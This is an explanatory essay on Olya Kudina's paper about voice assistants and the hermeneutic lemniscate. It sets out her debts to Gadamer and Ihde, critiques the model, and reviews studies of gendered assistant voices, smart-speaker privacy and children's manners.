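# Olya Kudina's "Alexa, who am I?": voice assistants and the hermeneutic lemniscate

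## The paper and the ideas it starts from

Voice assistants are programs that people control by speaking. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, which runs on its Echo loudspeakers, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. People use them to set alarms, play music, hear the news and switch on the lights. In *Alexa, who am I?*, Kudina (2021) argued that voice assistants also help shape how their users interpret the world, other people and themselves, and even what they value. Kudina made the same claim about all technologies and used voice assistants as the example. The title comes from a question that Alexa's owners ask it early on so that it can learn to recognise their voices.

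Olya Kudina is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. According to *Olya Kudina*, a profile from the university's publisher, TU Delft OPEN Publishing, she became curious about voice assistants during her doctorate at the University of Twente. She had noticed that the devices were changing how people at home, including small children, talked to each other. Her supervisor was Peter-Paul Verbeek, a leading figure in the school of thought the paper draws on.

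The paper appeared in the journal *Human Studies* (volume 44, pages 233–253), classed as a "Theoretical / Philosophical Paper". Kudina reports no experiment or interviews of her own and takes her evidence about how assistants affect people from other researchers, such as Druga and colleagues, who in 2017 studied children talking to these devices. She contributes a set of concepts for making sense of such findings, so a reader can accept either the findings or the concepts and doubt the other.

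Kudina examines how a voice assistant can take part in interpretation. An assistant processes whatever it picks up as a command or a request, even jokes, sarcasm and pleasantries, and people who want a result learn to be brief. Kudina thinks this may also change what they expect from the people around them. She takes her account of values from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who called them "ends in view" that guide what people do and that people form and revise as they act. Because values on this account can't be found simply by looking inside a person, Kudina studies them indirectly. She asks how people make sense of a new technology, expecting their moral concerns to surface as they do. For this she needs a theory of sense-making, which she builds from two older ones, by Hans-Georg Gadamer and Don Ihde.

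### Gadamer: the circle of understanding

Hermeneutics is the philosophical study of interpretation and understanding. It grew out of the problems of reading the Bible, and by the early nineteenth century writers such as Friedrich Schleiermacher had broadened it into a set of rules for interpreting any text. Gadamer (1900–2002), a German philosopher who learned much from Martin Heidegger, wanted to know what happens whenever anyone understands anything, rather than to improve those rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Hans-Georg Gadamer* explains that he saw understanding as a practical activity, always directed at a particular case, which no method could ground.

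His answer was the hermeneutic circle. In its older form, the circle described how a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through the parts. Heidegger made it more basic. To understand a painting, one must already have some grasp of it, if only as marks of paint on canvas, or there would be nothing to understand. In Gadamer's version, people interpret new things through their existing beliefs, then revise those beliefs in light of the interpretation and bring them to the next one.

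Someone who grew up on pop songs might put on a recording of a North Indian raga for the first time, expecting a beat and a recurring tune. For ten minutes one instrument plays without a beat, and she assumes the musician is tuning up. When the drums come in, she realises that the opening was an introduction, in which the player was laying out the notes of the piece. She now remembers the opening differently, and she will bring different expectations to her next raga.

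Gadamer would call what she brought to the recording prejudices. He used the word neutrally, since the German *Vorurteil*, like its Latin ancestor, literally means a pre-judgment, and he blamed the Enlightenment for the term's bad name. Prejudices in this sense make understanding possible. With no idea of what music is, the listener would have heard only noise. They can still be wrong, as hers was about the tuning up. Kudina holds that nobody can set all prior judgments aside, but that people should try to notice and get rid of the biases that stop them from seeing a new thing on its own terms.

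A third term, the fusion of horizons, describes what happens when this goes well. A horizon is whatever a person can take in from where she stands. In their preface to the English edition of Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1975; German original 1960), the translators explain that experience, in Gadamer's sense, widens a person's horizon only by overturning a perspective she already had, which she can then see was mistaken or at least narrow. The listener has reached a standpoint that takes in both kinds of music, without turning herself into an Indian musician through empathy or dismissing the raga as a failed pop song. She can now see the verse and chorus she grew up with as one of several ways to organise a piece.

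Gadamer wrote mainly about texts, art and history. Others had extended his account to any object a person might need to understand, and Kudina relies on that broader reading. She also adopts his view that the hermeneutic circle never closes, so every settled meaning is provisional and a new situation can reopen it.

### Ihde: technologies between people and the world

Don Ihde, an American philosopher at Stony Brook University in New York, founded postphenomenology, the school that studies how particular technologies shape human experience. It grew out of phenomenology, which examines how things come to appear to people as the things they are. In *Postphenomenology*, Ihde (2003) proposed starting from a body acting in the world instead of a subject enclosed in its own mind. He took from Dewey the idea of philosophy as a tool for concrete problems. He complained that ethicists usually work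 like an ambulance corps, arriving when the wounded already cover the battlefield, and he wanted philosophers to work in research and development instead. Kudina's paper is in this spirit, since it offers advice to designers as well as users.

The school's central idea, technological mediation, is that a technology in use helps shape what people perceive and do without determining it. This partly involves a trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* gives the example of an online chat, which brings a distant person close but reduces that person to text on a screen. A telescope likewise brings the moon nearer but cuts out the night sky around it.

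Mediation also shapes the people involved, and Kudina needs this part of the theory most. Postphenomenologists hold that who a person is and what the world is like both take shape in the relation between them, so a device does more than colour a fixed person's view of a fixed world. Carrying a mobile phone, for example, changes someone who is simply out into someone whom anyone with the number can reach.

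The theory allows for people using technology in unexpected ways. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, an article from a University of Twente course, notes that the typewriter and the telephone began as equipment for blind people and people who were hard of hearing, before everyone else started using them. Ihde used the term multistability to describe how the same artefact can have several uses and meanings, depending on the culture around it.

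Ihde also extended hermeneutics from texts to things, calling this material hermeneutics. Scientists often study reality through images or readings that instruments produce, and they have to interpret these much as a reader interprets a page. Kudina uses this idea to connect Gadamer's hermeneutics to voice assistants, since a loudspeaker reading out the news also presents the world in a particular form.

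Ihde sorted people's relations with technologies into four kinds. In an *embodiment* relation, which he wrote as (human–technology) → world, the technology joins the user's side. Someone used to wearing glasses, for example, looks through them at the street without noticing them. In a *hermeneutic* relation, written as human → (technology–world), the technology joins the world's side. The user looks at the device and reads the world from it, as a doctor does with a brain scan, or as a practised map reader does when they look at the paper and see hills. In a *background* relation, the technology works without anyone paying attention to it, as central heating and Wi-Fi usually do.

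Kudina's one-line description of *alterity* relations departs from Ihde's. Alterity means otherness. For Ihde, a person in this relation deals with the technology as a quasi-other, something that seems to have a world of its own, while the ordinary world recedes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone playing with a robot dog and writes the relation as I–technology–[world], with brackets to show that the world has receded. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, a study of ChatGPT in these terms, follow earlier commentators in holding that the technology need not actually be an other, as long as the user perceives it as one.

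Kudina, by contrast, describes alterity as interacting with a technology "to access the world", and her example is a cash machine. This is a standard example, and the Twente article on FutureLearn also puts cash machines under alterity, but it leaves the world in the background of the exchange. Kudina's wording makes access to the world the purpose of the exchange, which brings her version close to the hermeneutic relation.

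The difference shows in what people ask a voice assistant. Someone who asks Alexa about tomorrow's weather wants to know about the weather, while a child who asks Alexa what its favourite colour is wants to know about Alexa. The same household may ask both kinds of question within a minute, which Ihde's scheme allows because he thought of his four relations as a continuum. Kudina concentrates on the hermeneutic relation as the most relevant to sense-making, and adds in a note that all four involve some kind of interpretation.

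### Appropriation

Kudina's own starting concept is appropriation, which she defines as the side of human interpretation that lets people "make technologies our own by attributing them with meaning and continuously revising it". The concept clearly draws on Gadamer. A person brings prior judgments to an unfamiliar device and has to adjust some of them to fit the device among them.

Appropriation has two sides. The projective side consists of people's ideas about what a technology is, what it resembles and whether it has a place in their lives. These ideas start with the first news story or advert, and Kudina points out that at that stage people mostly encounter promises, demonstration videos and other people's fears rather than the technology itself. The practical side is what people learn by using the technology and living with it. For instance, a new owner of a smart speaker discovers that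 it handles requests poorly while music is playing, and that its position in the room makes a difference.

The two sides keep correcting each other. Kudina imagines parents who put a smart speaker in their child's bedroom to tell bedtime stories. Later they hear on the news about the privacy risks of such devices, or notice glitches in their own, and take it out. They now see the speaker as a risk rather than a storyteller, and their use of it has changed too, although the device itself is the same.

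Researchers in science and technology studies already had a narrower concept of appropriation than Kudina's. In their work on the "domestication" of technology, the process by which a household tames a new product, appropriation is the stage at which people buy the product and bring it home. These researchers mainly study how people negotiate an accepted meaning for it. Kudina thinks this work neglects ethics. In her sense, appropriation begins before any purchase and has no final stage, so even people who decide from what they have read never to have a smart speaker at home have begun to appropriate it.

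This wider sense connects the concept to values. Some of the prior judgments that people bring to a device are moral, such as those about privacy or how a child should speak to adults. Someone working out what to make of a voice assistant has to draw on these judgments, perhaps without ever having put them into words, and may come to see them differently. Kudina counts at least three parties to any appropriation: the person, the technology, and the social and cultural world in which they meet. Her figure-eight model, the hermeneutic lemniscate, is meant to show how meaning passes between them.

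## The hermeneutic lemniscate and the argument for it

A lemniscate is a figure eight lying on its side, the curve that serves as the sign for infinity (∞). Kudina uses it to picture how a person, a technology and the surrounding world produce meaning together. She doesn't set out her case in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. People understand new things through their prior judgments, and each new understanding revises those judgments.
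2. People often reach the world through technologies, which select part of it and present it in a particular form.
3. Gadamer's circle of understanding has no place for the technology. Ihde's scheme has one, but shows no path by which the mediated world comes back to change the person. Peter-Paul Verbeek held that people and their world shape each other, but didn't explain how.
4. An account of interpretation therefore needs three active parts (person, technology and world) and a path that leads back to the person.

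Kudina takes the claim about prior judgments from Gadamer and the claim about technologies from Ihde. She adds the criticism of earlier writers and the lemniscate, which she draws to answer that criticism.

### What the earlier accounts leave out

Kudina uses the example of playing music to criticize Gadamer's hermeneutic circle. According to the circle, a listener makes sense of a song in a kind of dialogue with the artist, adjusting her expectations to the artist's style. With a smart speaker, she also has to name the song in a form the device can process, pronounce it clearly, keep the room quiet and have a working internet connection. All this affects what she hears and how, but the circle links person and world directly, leaving out the device. *Digital hermeneutics*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, supports Kudina's historical claim that classical hermeneutics took no interest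 in technology.

"Straight" is a little unfair to Gadamer, though. In a later book, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Kudina explains that for Gadamer people grasp reality through language, which works like a lens and helps to produce what they see. He already placed language between the person and the world but had no account of devices in that position, so Kudina is extending his theory here more than correcting it.

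Kudina considered other philosophers of technology before settling on Ihde. Hubert Dreyfus and Albert Borgmann treated technology mainly as an obstacle to understanding, and Rafael Capurro left people too small a part in interpretation for her purposes. Ihde gave both people and devices a role in interpretation. He also described the perceiving person as having two "bodies". Body One is the physical body, which has a location, senses things and moves in its own way. Body Two is the body as history and culture have formed it. Someone using a voice assistant needs Body One to speak at the right speed and volume, and Body Two to know what a news bulletin is and how far to trust it.

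Kudina argues that a device which alters what people perceive must also alter the stock of experience, in both bodies, that they bring to what they perceive next. Ihde's formula for the hermeneutic relation, human → (technology–world), has no arrow for this change. In his 2005 book *What Things Do*, Verbeek called the mutual shaping of people and world "co-constitution". Kudina draws this as Ihde's formula with circular arrows around it, and criticizes Verbeek for not explaining how the feedback works.

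The complaint is weak as a point about notation. Ihde's arrows show what a person's attention is directed at, and leaving out a return arrow doesn't mean that nothing returns. Some relations in the same tradition also have two-way arrows. A table in *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (2021) lists immersion, as in virtual reality, as I ↔ technology/world, and the cyborg relation, as with a pacemaker, as (I/technology) ↔ world. The complaint is fairer as a point about explanation, because a double-headed arrow doesn't explain how a device changes its user. The lemniscate should then also be judged by whether it explains this.

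### Asking Alexa for the news

In Kudina's drawing, H (the human) is on the left, W (the world) on the right and T (the technology) where the line crosses itself. Her worked example is a person asking Alexa for the local news.

The upper left curve represents the command. The person says the wake word, chooses a station and gives a clear instruction. The line then crosses to the lower right, where the device combines her request with its settings, such as her location, and with its databases and options. The upper right curve represents the news item, with whatever message its makers gave it. The line then crosses back to the lower left, where she hears the item in a particular voice, female by default on many assistants, from a chatty or formal persona, and perhaps over a bad connection.

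The lemniscate's line passes through the technology twice because the device affects both what the person can ask for and how she must ask, and then the form of the answer. A circle with the device marked on it would not show this. Kudina also insists that the figure shows one process rather than two joined circles, one linking person and technology and the other linking technology and world, although an analyst may examine one part at a time.

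Kudina calls this back-and-forth a fusion of horizons, which seems too grand a term for a local bulletin. Gadamer's term describes someone reaching a wider standpoint, and most bulletins don't change people's standpoint. The term better fits the parents who take the smart speaker out of their child's bedroom, since they come to see the device differently.

The parents' case also shows that the figure is incomplete. They may learn about the privacy risks from the television or a neighbour, but every line between H and W runs through T, so if T is the speaker, the figure can't show the warning reaching them. Kudina allows for this in her text, where new information about a device can reopen its meaning. To show it in the figure, she would need a second lemniscate for the television and, for the neighbour, a line that doesn't pass through a technology.

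In Kudina's view, all three parts contribute to the meaning, so technology isn't the centre of the process even though T is at the crossing. An analyst can therefore start with any part but has to cover the other two as well. Someone might begin with the device and ask what uses its design encourages, or with the culture and ask why households in Asia might take up voice assistants faster than households in Europe. Kudina began with the person because she wanted to know how people make sense of themselves along with their devices.

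The line has no end either, so any meaning is settled only temporarily. Kudina connects this with what Ihde called multistability. A voice assistant may be a companion, teacher, narrator and dictionary in the same home. She concludes that designers can never fully determine what people will do with a product. The possibilities are still limited, as the "stability" in the term suggests.

### Explaining the return path

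Kudina faulted Verbeek for asserting feedback without explaining it, and a critic could say that she only draws it in a diagram without explaining it either. Her best reply is that each mediated experience becomes a prior judgment for the next one. For example, someone who gets the news from Alexa for a year might come to expect news to be short and available on demand, and then find a newspaper article long-winded. Their experience with Alexa then affects how they interpret something else, even when the device is off.

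This explains more than a pair of circular arrows would, but the explanation is Gadamer's. He already held that what people come to understand becomes part of what they use to understand other things. Kudina adds that devices contribute to this process. Neither of them explains why some experiences revise a judgment while most have no effect. People ask for the weather hundreds of times, and a theory of the return path should address whether the hundredth time matters.

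More recently, Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, described meaning as unfolding across "a recursive loop" with four movements: affective resonance, friction, public articulation and sedimentation (the settling of meanings into shared habits and standards). These movements give a researcher more to look for than the lemniscate alone, but they still don't predict which meanings will settle.

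It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against the model. If a family changes its mind about a smart speaker, that counts as revision, and if its view stays the same for ten years, that counts as meaning that is stable for the time being. Kudina could fairly answer that the lemniscate is a framework for asking questions rather than a hypothesis to be refuted. Its value would then depend on whether it helps people notice things they would otherwise miss.

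Particular claims based on the lemniscate can be tested. Researchers could give similar households assistants that differ only in persona, one chatty and one curt, and ask the families before and several months afterwards what they expect of the device and of each other. If both groups changed in the same way, or not at all, the persona would have added nothing to the return path in that case. That result wouldn't refute the lemniscate itself, which doesn't specify how much each part contributes.

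### Misheard speech and talking devices

Kudina also uses the failures of speech recognition as evidence against Ihde's theory. Studies from 2006 to 2020 found that speech recognition systems performed poorly on the speech of people with a cleft lip and palate or a history of oral cancer or stroke. She takes this as an example of what goes wrong when Body One has no proper place in the process. The systems also made errors with accents and with non-native speakers of English, which she attributes to a scheme that gives Body Two no way to communicate back.

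The inference doesn't work. A speech recogniser misrecognises an accent because of how engineers built it and whose voices they trained it on. Adopting the lemniscate wouldn't change that, and better training data could fix the fault without any change to Ihde's theory. A more modest objection, that a scheme with a generic "human" in it makes such exclusions easy to overlook, also applies to the lemniscate, which has a generic H. Kudina also describes the exclusions with Ihde's own concepts, the two bodies.

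The same studies would serve her better as evidence of a return path. Pyae and Scifleet, whose 2018 work on Google Home she cites, found that non-native speakers had to change how they pictured the device and how they instructed it. The technology thus changed what its users brought to the next exchange. This change is small and confined to dealings with the device, but researchers could observe and measure it, which they couldn't do with most of what the argument offers.

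Another doubt is whether Kudina should have chosen the hermeneutic relation, in which people read a device to learn about the world. *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* gives thermometers and maps as the standard examples of this relation and places robots, as quasi-others, under alterity. A voice assistant has a name and answers when spoken to, so it seems closer to a robot than to a thermometer.

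Kudina replies in her footnote on Ihde's four relations that, in an alterity relation, material hermeneutics would look at how a device's design communicates certain ways of dealing with it. Alexa's name, voice and wake word encourage people to treat it as someone to talk to, and people have to interpret those cues. Her reply preserves the general claim that interpretation is involved whichever relation applies. But it leaves a difficulty for the lemniscate, because the right-hand loop seems empty when a child asks Alexa for its favourite colour.

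The people at Amazon who decided how Alexa should respond do belong to the world, but in a different sense from the one in the news example, where W supplies the events that the bulletin reports. Elsewhere Kudina describes W as the sociocultural setting that gives a device its meaning, a "soundboard" for appropriation. In the child's bedroom, the speaker presents the world of a fairy tale, but the relevant setting is a public argument about privacy, which turns the parents against the device. Using W for both content and setting makes the model easy to apply but also rather loose.

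### Studying sense-making through interviews

Chapter 5 of *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* repeats the 2021 argument largely word for word, as Kudina acknowledges in a note, with the same three figures and news bulletin. She now presents the lemniscate as the principle behind "moral hermeneutics", her term for how people make moral sense of things in their dealings with technologies.

In 2021 Kudina credited the lemniscate with showing that smart-speaker owners need not choose between giving up their privacy and giving up the device. In the book she makes the same point but no longer credits the lemniscate. The point doesn't depend on it, since it needs only the observation that some owners unplug their speakers for part of the day.

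The book does add a method. Kudina had earlier analysed 96 YouTube comments on Google Glass smart glasses and found that written comments recorded people's conclusions but little of how they reached them. Verbeek had suggested conversation analysis, which studies, for example, how speakers take turns and hold each other to account. Kudina thought researchers would learn more from this about how people talk than about what they mean. It also relies on naturally occurring talk, and people seldom chat about a product that isn't on sale yet.

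Kudina chose Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis (IPA), a method from psychology. The researcher holds long, loosely structured interviews with a few people, often no more than ten. She then reads the transcripts repeatedly, looking for themes within each interview and then across all of them. IPA researchers call this a double hermeneutic, because they are interpreting other people's interpretations. They don't claim their results hold for a whole population, and they quote their interviewees at length so that readers can check the analysis.

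Kudina tried the method on seven Dutch adults, aged 26 to 56, from four provinces. They discussed a chip that might one day let couples sort sperm at home and choose the sex of a child. The chip existed only as a prototype for analysing sperm, and its developers had no plans for human sex selection. She found five themes: good parenthood, the link between sex and gender, the pressure to be perfect, naturalness, and freedom of choice.

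On freedom of choice, three of the seven compared the chip with assisted dying. Two, whom she calls Matthias and Hendriks, thought that a liberal society should let people decide about their own lives, but that choosing a child's sex means deciding for someone else. The third, Paul, thought that if the law allows assisted dying, it should also allow the chip. All three applied a prior judgment about liberty to a new technology, roughly as one would expect from the lemniscate's upper left curve.

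The return path is harder to find in these interviews. Nobody had used the chip, and without a second round of interviews Kudina couldn't see whether anyone's values had changed. The closest example is Hendriks's story about his parents, devout Christians who kept cows. At first they refused to use sex selection on their herd because they thought it would interfere with God's plan. After his father got a third male calf in a row, they slowly began to accept it. They revised a moral judgment while living with a technological option, but the story is their son's recollection and concerns cattle. The chapter includes no interviews about voice assistants.

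Innocenti (2025), in *Moral Hermeneutics in R&D Teams*, applied the method in a company. Innocenti objected that this line of work had studied people who use technologies, or might use them, but had overlooked the doubts of the people developing them. Over two days in July 2024, Innocenti interviewed the ten-member research and development team of a start-up that makes equipment for beehives. The team included a beekeeper, designers, software developers and an AI researcher. Their product monitors the health of a honeybee colony, protects it against threats such as the varroa mite, and uses the pollen the bees collect to track the state of the local environment.

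Everyone on the team wanted both to do good technical work and to help nature. Innocenti sorted their remarks by the conjunction that best expressed how the two aims were related. For some it was "and", because they thought the company should protect the planet and also make money. One person joined the aims with "the more … the more", since software that costs less to run also uses less energy. Another preferred solar panels to a generator, although they might work less well. The conjunction for the sharpest conflicts was "but". For example, the hives need materials that do little harm to the environment, but the equipment stands outside all year and has to be very tough.

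Innocenti argues that these open conflicts may be the most useful, because a team that admits to one can look for a technical solution. For example, stronger honeybee colonies can threaten wild bees. Rather than simply limiting the number of hives, the team might ask whether the equipment on the hives could also help wild bees. Innocenti adds that writers on multistability have neglected such overlaps. Ihde's example of gunpowder, which was used for fireworks in China and weapons in Europe, shows one technology developing in two directions, not one device serving two purposes at once.

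This gives the lemniscate a use that Kudina's examples don't. The parents in those examples change their minds about a speaker that stays the same, whereas developers can change the device. Innocenti would prefer that they change it, arguing that a business free to reinterpret its values may do so to suit itself. The evidence for this advice is thin so far. The company funded the doctoral research that the paper is part of, and Innocenti didn't follow the team afterwards to see whether the people who said "but" found more solutions than those who said "and".

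## How voice assistants affect moral perceptions, actions and values

People bring prior judgments to a device, including moral ones, and Kudina looks for the device's effects on these moral judgments at three levels. A voice assistant may change how its users perceive something morally, what they do about a moral concern, or what they value. Verbeek had already written about moral perceptions and actions, and Kudina added the claim about values.

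### Perceptions: female voices and replies to abuse

When Kudina wrote, most assistants spoke in a female voice by default and responded mildly to abuse. She argues that this encourages an image of women as docile servants who can never refuse a request. Her main evidence is a test that the journalist Leah Fessler published in February 2017 on the news site Quartz. Fessler spoke sexual insults, comments and demands to Siri, Alexa, Google Home and Microsoft's Cortana, and noted their replies. She repeated the insults to see whether the replies would become firmer. Kudina calls this an ethnographic study, but Fessler tested the assistants herself rather than observing other people using them.

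Most replies were evasive, some were grateful or flirtatious, and very few objected. Siri first answered one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa answered several with thanks for the feedback. Google Home mostly failed to understand. Siri said "Stop" only after Fessler had made a remark such as "You're hot" eight times in a row. She then repeated harmless sentences, including "You are a giraffe", and Siri did not tell her to stop. Apple's programmers had apparently written the "Stop" reply for harassment but set it to trigger only after many repetitions.

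In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser tried similar remarks on a wider range of systems and found that the commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. The replies are therefore well documented, but there is little evidence of how they affect attitudes to women. Fessler wrote that such replies "intensify rape culture", although her test included no users whose attitudes she could measure. The staff of Stanford's Gendered Innovations project inserted "may" when they quoted that sentence.

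Kudina also cites a 2019 UNESCO report, in which West and colleagues said that the spread of female-voiced assistants "reflects, reinforces and spreads gender bias". The easiest part to believe is that it reflects bias. It would reinforce and spread bias through repetition, because the more often people hear a woman's voice taking orders, the more they might expect real women to take them. This is plausible, but to show it, researchers would have to measure people's attitudes before and after they lived with an assistant. A 2018 survey by the software company LivePerson found that 85 per cent of respondents knew the default voice was usually female and that 53 per cent had never thought about why. Gadamer might have called this a prejudice operating unnoticed, but the survey didn't test whether the voices had strengthened it.

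*Alexa, define empowerment*, a companion paper by Kudina and Coeckelbergh, cites a 1997 study by Nass, Moon and Green as showing that female voices promote stereotypes. The study was about "gender-stereotypic responses to computers with voices", so it concerns stereotypes that people apply to machines, which is the outward path of the lemniscate. Kudina worries about the return path, from the machine back to how people see women, which the study did not test.

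Kudina's paper still describes the assistants' 2017 replies in the present tense, although the companies have since changed some of what Fessler recorded. Amazon told Fessler that it had given Alexa a "disengagement mode" in spring 2017, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple under fire for Siri's responses to 'sexual harassment'* (2017). By April 2019, Siri replied "I don't know how to respond to that" to the insult it had once answered with "I'd blush if I could". In 2021, Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and asked new users to choose a voice, and Amazon added a male voice for Alexa.

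Kudina also welcomes Q, a genderless voice that designers and researchers released for voice assistants in 2019, as another response. Q removes the association with women, but an assistant with this voice could still thank people for insulting it. Merely calling an assistant genderless doesn't remove even that association. In 2017, Siri described itself as "genderless like cacti", but Fessler heard a British woman's voice.

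### Actions: living with a listening device

A smart speaker's microphone stays on to detect the wake word. The companies that make these speakers have employed people to listen to some of the recordings. Kudina is interested in how owners can keep the speaker while limiting what it picks up.

Her most inventive example is Project Alias, which a group of designers published in 2018. They put a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, inside a 3D-printed cap that sits on the speaker. The cap plays white noise into the microphones so the speaker can't make out the conversation in the room. When someone says a wake word the owner has chosen, the noise stops and the speaker works as usual. The designers put the code and instructions online for anyone to use.

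The companion paper includes the interviews about voice assistants that Kudina's book lacks. In 2019 she interviewed eight people in the United States, aged 19 to 62, most of whom owned Amazon devices. She analysed the interviews with the same method she used for the sex-selection chip. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, contributed the idea of treating technology use as a performance, in which a device directs people's movements and they improvise in response.

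One interviewee, whom the paper calls Gwyneth, heard a news report through her smart speaker about another one recording a conversation in someone's home. Her case fits the lemniscate better than that of Kudina's parents, because the device delivered the warning that changed what it meant to her. Gwyneth began unplugging the speaker and eventually plugged it in only when she needed it. She did this partly for privacy and partly because the device mistook other words for its name and interrupted dinner with her partner.

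Keira, who lived with her parents in a home with five of the devices, heard about the same kind of incident and changed nothing. She said her family had nothing to hide and that "all the good that Alexa does for us" outweighed the risk. Joanne's 12-year-old sister was frightened when she realised that the speaker by her bed might be recording her. She seemed to picture a man sitting nearby and taking notes. Joanne told her the process was mechanical, but admitted, "I think we might have lied." Nobody was sitting nearby, but the companies did employ people to review recordings.

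Kudina and Coeckelbergh argue that users take back some power from the supplier when they unplug a speaker, cover it or laugh at its mistakes. They admit that users don't regain all of it, and that Keira's reasoning is exactly what Amazon would want. Even so, they end by describing people and technologies as partners in a dance that the technologies don't lead.

That seems too optimistic. Unplugging a speaker or covering it with Project Alias reduces accidental listening, but neither gives the owner any control over a deliberate command once the supplier has it. The supplier is also part of the relationship between user and device, and it can change the terms for everyone at once after the sale. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let some Echo owners have their commands processed on the device instead of on its servers. Owners who objected could still unplug the speaker, but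 then they couldn't use it.

The interviews reveal more about a separate problem, power within the household. Whoever holds the main account can read a log of what everyone has said to the linked devices. Keira's father asked Alexa "What did I miss?" every morning, which let the family know that he would notice any purchase. Another interviewee, Suzan, knew parents who had found out from the log that their children, who didn't know it existed, were asking Alexa for homework answers. Kudina and Coeckelbergh add that an abusive partner can use the same access to monitor a spouse. Project Alias would protect none of these people, since it leaves the log of deliberate requests in place.

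The evidence is better for moral actions than for moral perceptions, since Gwyneth changed her behaviour partly because of a moral concern. Other changes in the interviews are only habits. Joanne's family got so used to asking Alexa for the lights that they forgot where the switch was, and once sat in the dark while the device restarted. Kudina and Coeckelbergh reasonably count this as a change in practical knowledge, but it didn't involve anyone's morals.

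### Values: what counts as good communication

Kudina's third and most ambitious claim is that talking to assistants can affect the value of good and meaningful communication itself. Her evidence comes from studies of non-native speakers, children and adults' manners.

In *See what I'm saying?*, Wu, Rough and colleagues (2020) had native and non-native English speakers use Google Assistant on a smartphone and a smart speaker, then interviewed them. The native speakers kept their commands short because they thought the system was limited. The non-native speakers found the assistant insensitive to their needs, and planned what to say around what they saw as the limits of their own English. Kudina takes this to mean that they blamed themselves for the device's errors.

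If so, that is a real harm, and perhaps a moral one, since a person thinks less of her English because a company's product couldn't recognize it. But Wu and colleagues studied how people plan their speech and what they think of the device. Someone may rehearse a sentence before saying it to Google and still want as much patience and interest from her friends as before.

The study of manners is evidence against Kudina's claim, at least for adults. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to their university, BYU Marriott, they had expected people's treatment of assistants to affect their dealings with others. They found little reason to think it made adults ruder, and Gaskin concluded that adults needn't say "please" to Siri. Kudina reports this fairly. The result doesn't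 rule out a subtler change, since people can stay polite while growing less patient with a long story.

She adds Burton and Gaskin's suggestion that children may be more susceptible, because their habits are less settled. The four works she cites on children support this to different degrees:

- Druga and colleagues (2017) found that a voice interface and a steady supply of answers made children more inclined to treat the device as a person, and to trust it much as they would a role model. They called their work "initial explorations".
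- Ureta and colleagues (2020) reported that the devices' short waiting times, interruptions and mishearings had a bad effect on children's speech and thinking.
- Wiederhold (2018) reasoned from the design of the devices. They never tell a child off and they reward short commands, so children learn to expect instant gratification.
- Bonfert and colleagues (2018) built an assistant that rebukes impolite commands, as a possible remedy. Amazon made a similar move that year with a children's edition of its Echo speaker, which encouraged "please" and "thank you".

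The first two are findings about how children see a device and how they speak. Wiederhold expresses a worry, and Bonfert's assistant was designed to address one. As Kudina reports them, none followed children from conversations with a device to conversations with people and found a change in what they wanted from a conversation. A child who barks orders at Alexa may have learned that Alexa responds to them, and may also know that this doesn't work with people.

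Kudina asks whether parents should leave the teaching of manners to a device, even if it can do the job. She quotes Wiederhold's view that children need "the discomfort of confronting an obstacle", and draws on Ureta and colleagues to recommend that designers use stories and conversations involving several speakers, so that children learn to consider other people. This advice is sensible whether or not assistants change values, because parents don't need proof of a lasting moral change to decide that a device shouldn't interrupt their child.

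Gwyneth's dinner comes closer than any of the other evidence to showing a value at work. She valued undisturbed time with her partner, and the speaker's interruptions made her notice how much. She acted on that value by unplugging the speaker, so the device seems to have confirmed something she already cared about.

### Value dynamism

Kudina would count Gwyneth's case as "value dynamism", a term she introduces in her 2023 book for the way technologies bring people's existing values to light. People may then reaffirm those values, give one more weight than another, question the usual definition of a value or find a new meaning for it. Since reaffirming a value counts, a value can be dynamic without changing, which makes value dynamism easy to find and less surprising than it sounds. Kudina and Coeckelbergh add that the social setting can turn these individual shifts into a wider value change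 or stop them from going further.

The book has better examples of wider change than voice assistants. The contraceptive pill loosened the link between sex and reproduction, which made room for new attitudes to homosexuality. Mobile phones made private conversations in public places acceptable. In both cases, a standard shifted for whole societies, and people now apply the new standard without thinking of the technology that helped produce it.

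If technologies can shape the values by which we judge them, it is hard to see from what standpoint anyone could criticise them. Suppose that a generation raised with voice assistants comes to believe that good conversation is brief and to the point. They would judge the assistants by that standard and find them excellent. An older critic who misses digressions would be applying a standard they do not share, and they could fairly ask why they should accept it.

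Kudina presents this problem as a new version of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. In Kudina's version, critics who judge a technology early don't know what values people will hold later, but if they wait, the technology may already have altered the values they judge it by.

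Kudina's reply begins with Dewey, who rejected the idea that values are eternal and universal because it cuts them off from the conflicts people face. He also rejected the idea that values are mere likings. His example was a doctor, who has a general idea of health drawn from many individual cases but has to find out what health would mean for this patient, with this history and these complaints. In the same way, someone might start from the idea that people in a good conversation try to understand each other, and then work out what that requires when a child is talking to a voice assistant. Values can therefore change, but not every change is justified, because a revised value still has to work in practice.

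Following Verbeek, Kudina thinks ethicists should accompany a technology's design, use and regulation and help the people involved make informed choices, rather than decide which technologies to allow. To judge neither too early nor too late, they should study how people already rethink their values when they encounter a new device, and look only a little way ahead. Tsjalling Swierstra, by contrast, writes scenarios of how morals and technologies might develop together, often set in the distant future. Ibo van de Poel distrusts prediction and treats new technologies as social experiments that need rules. Kudina thinks her interviews could supplement both approaches, though she concedes she hasn't shown how this would work in practice.

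Dewey's reply deals well with the most sweeping form of the objection. A device is unlikely to alter all of someone's values at once, so people can use the values it hasn't affected to examine the ones it has. Someone who has come to prize brevity may still care about fairness, and notice that expecting brevity is unfair to a child who needs time to finish a sentence. People who have never owned a voice assistant can also tell her what she has stopped noticing.

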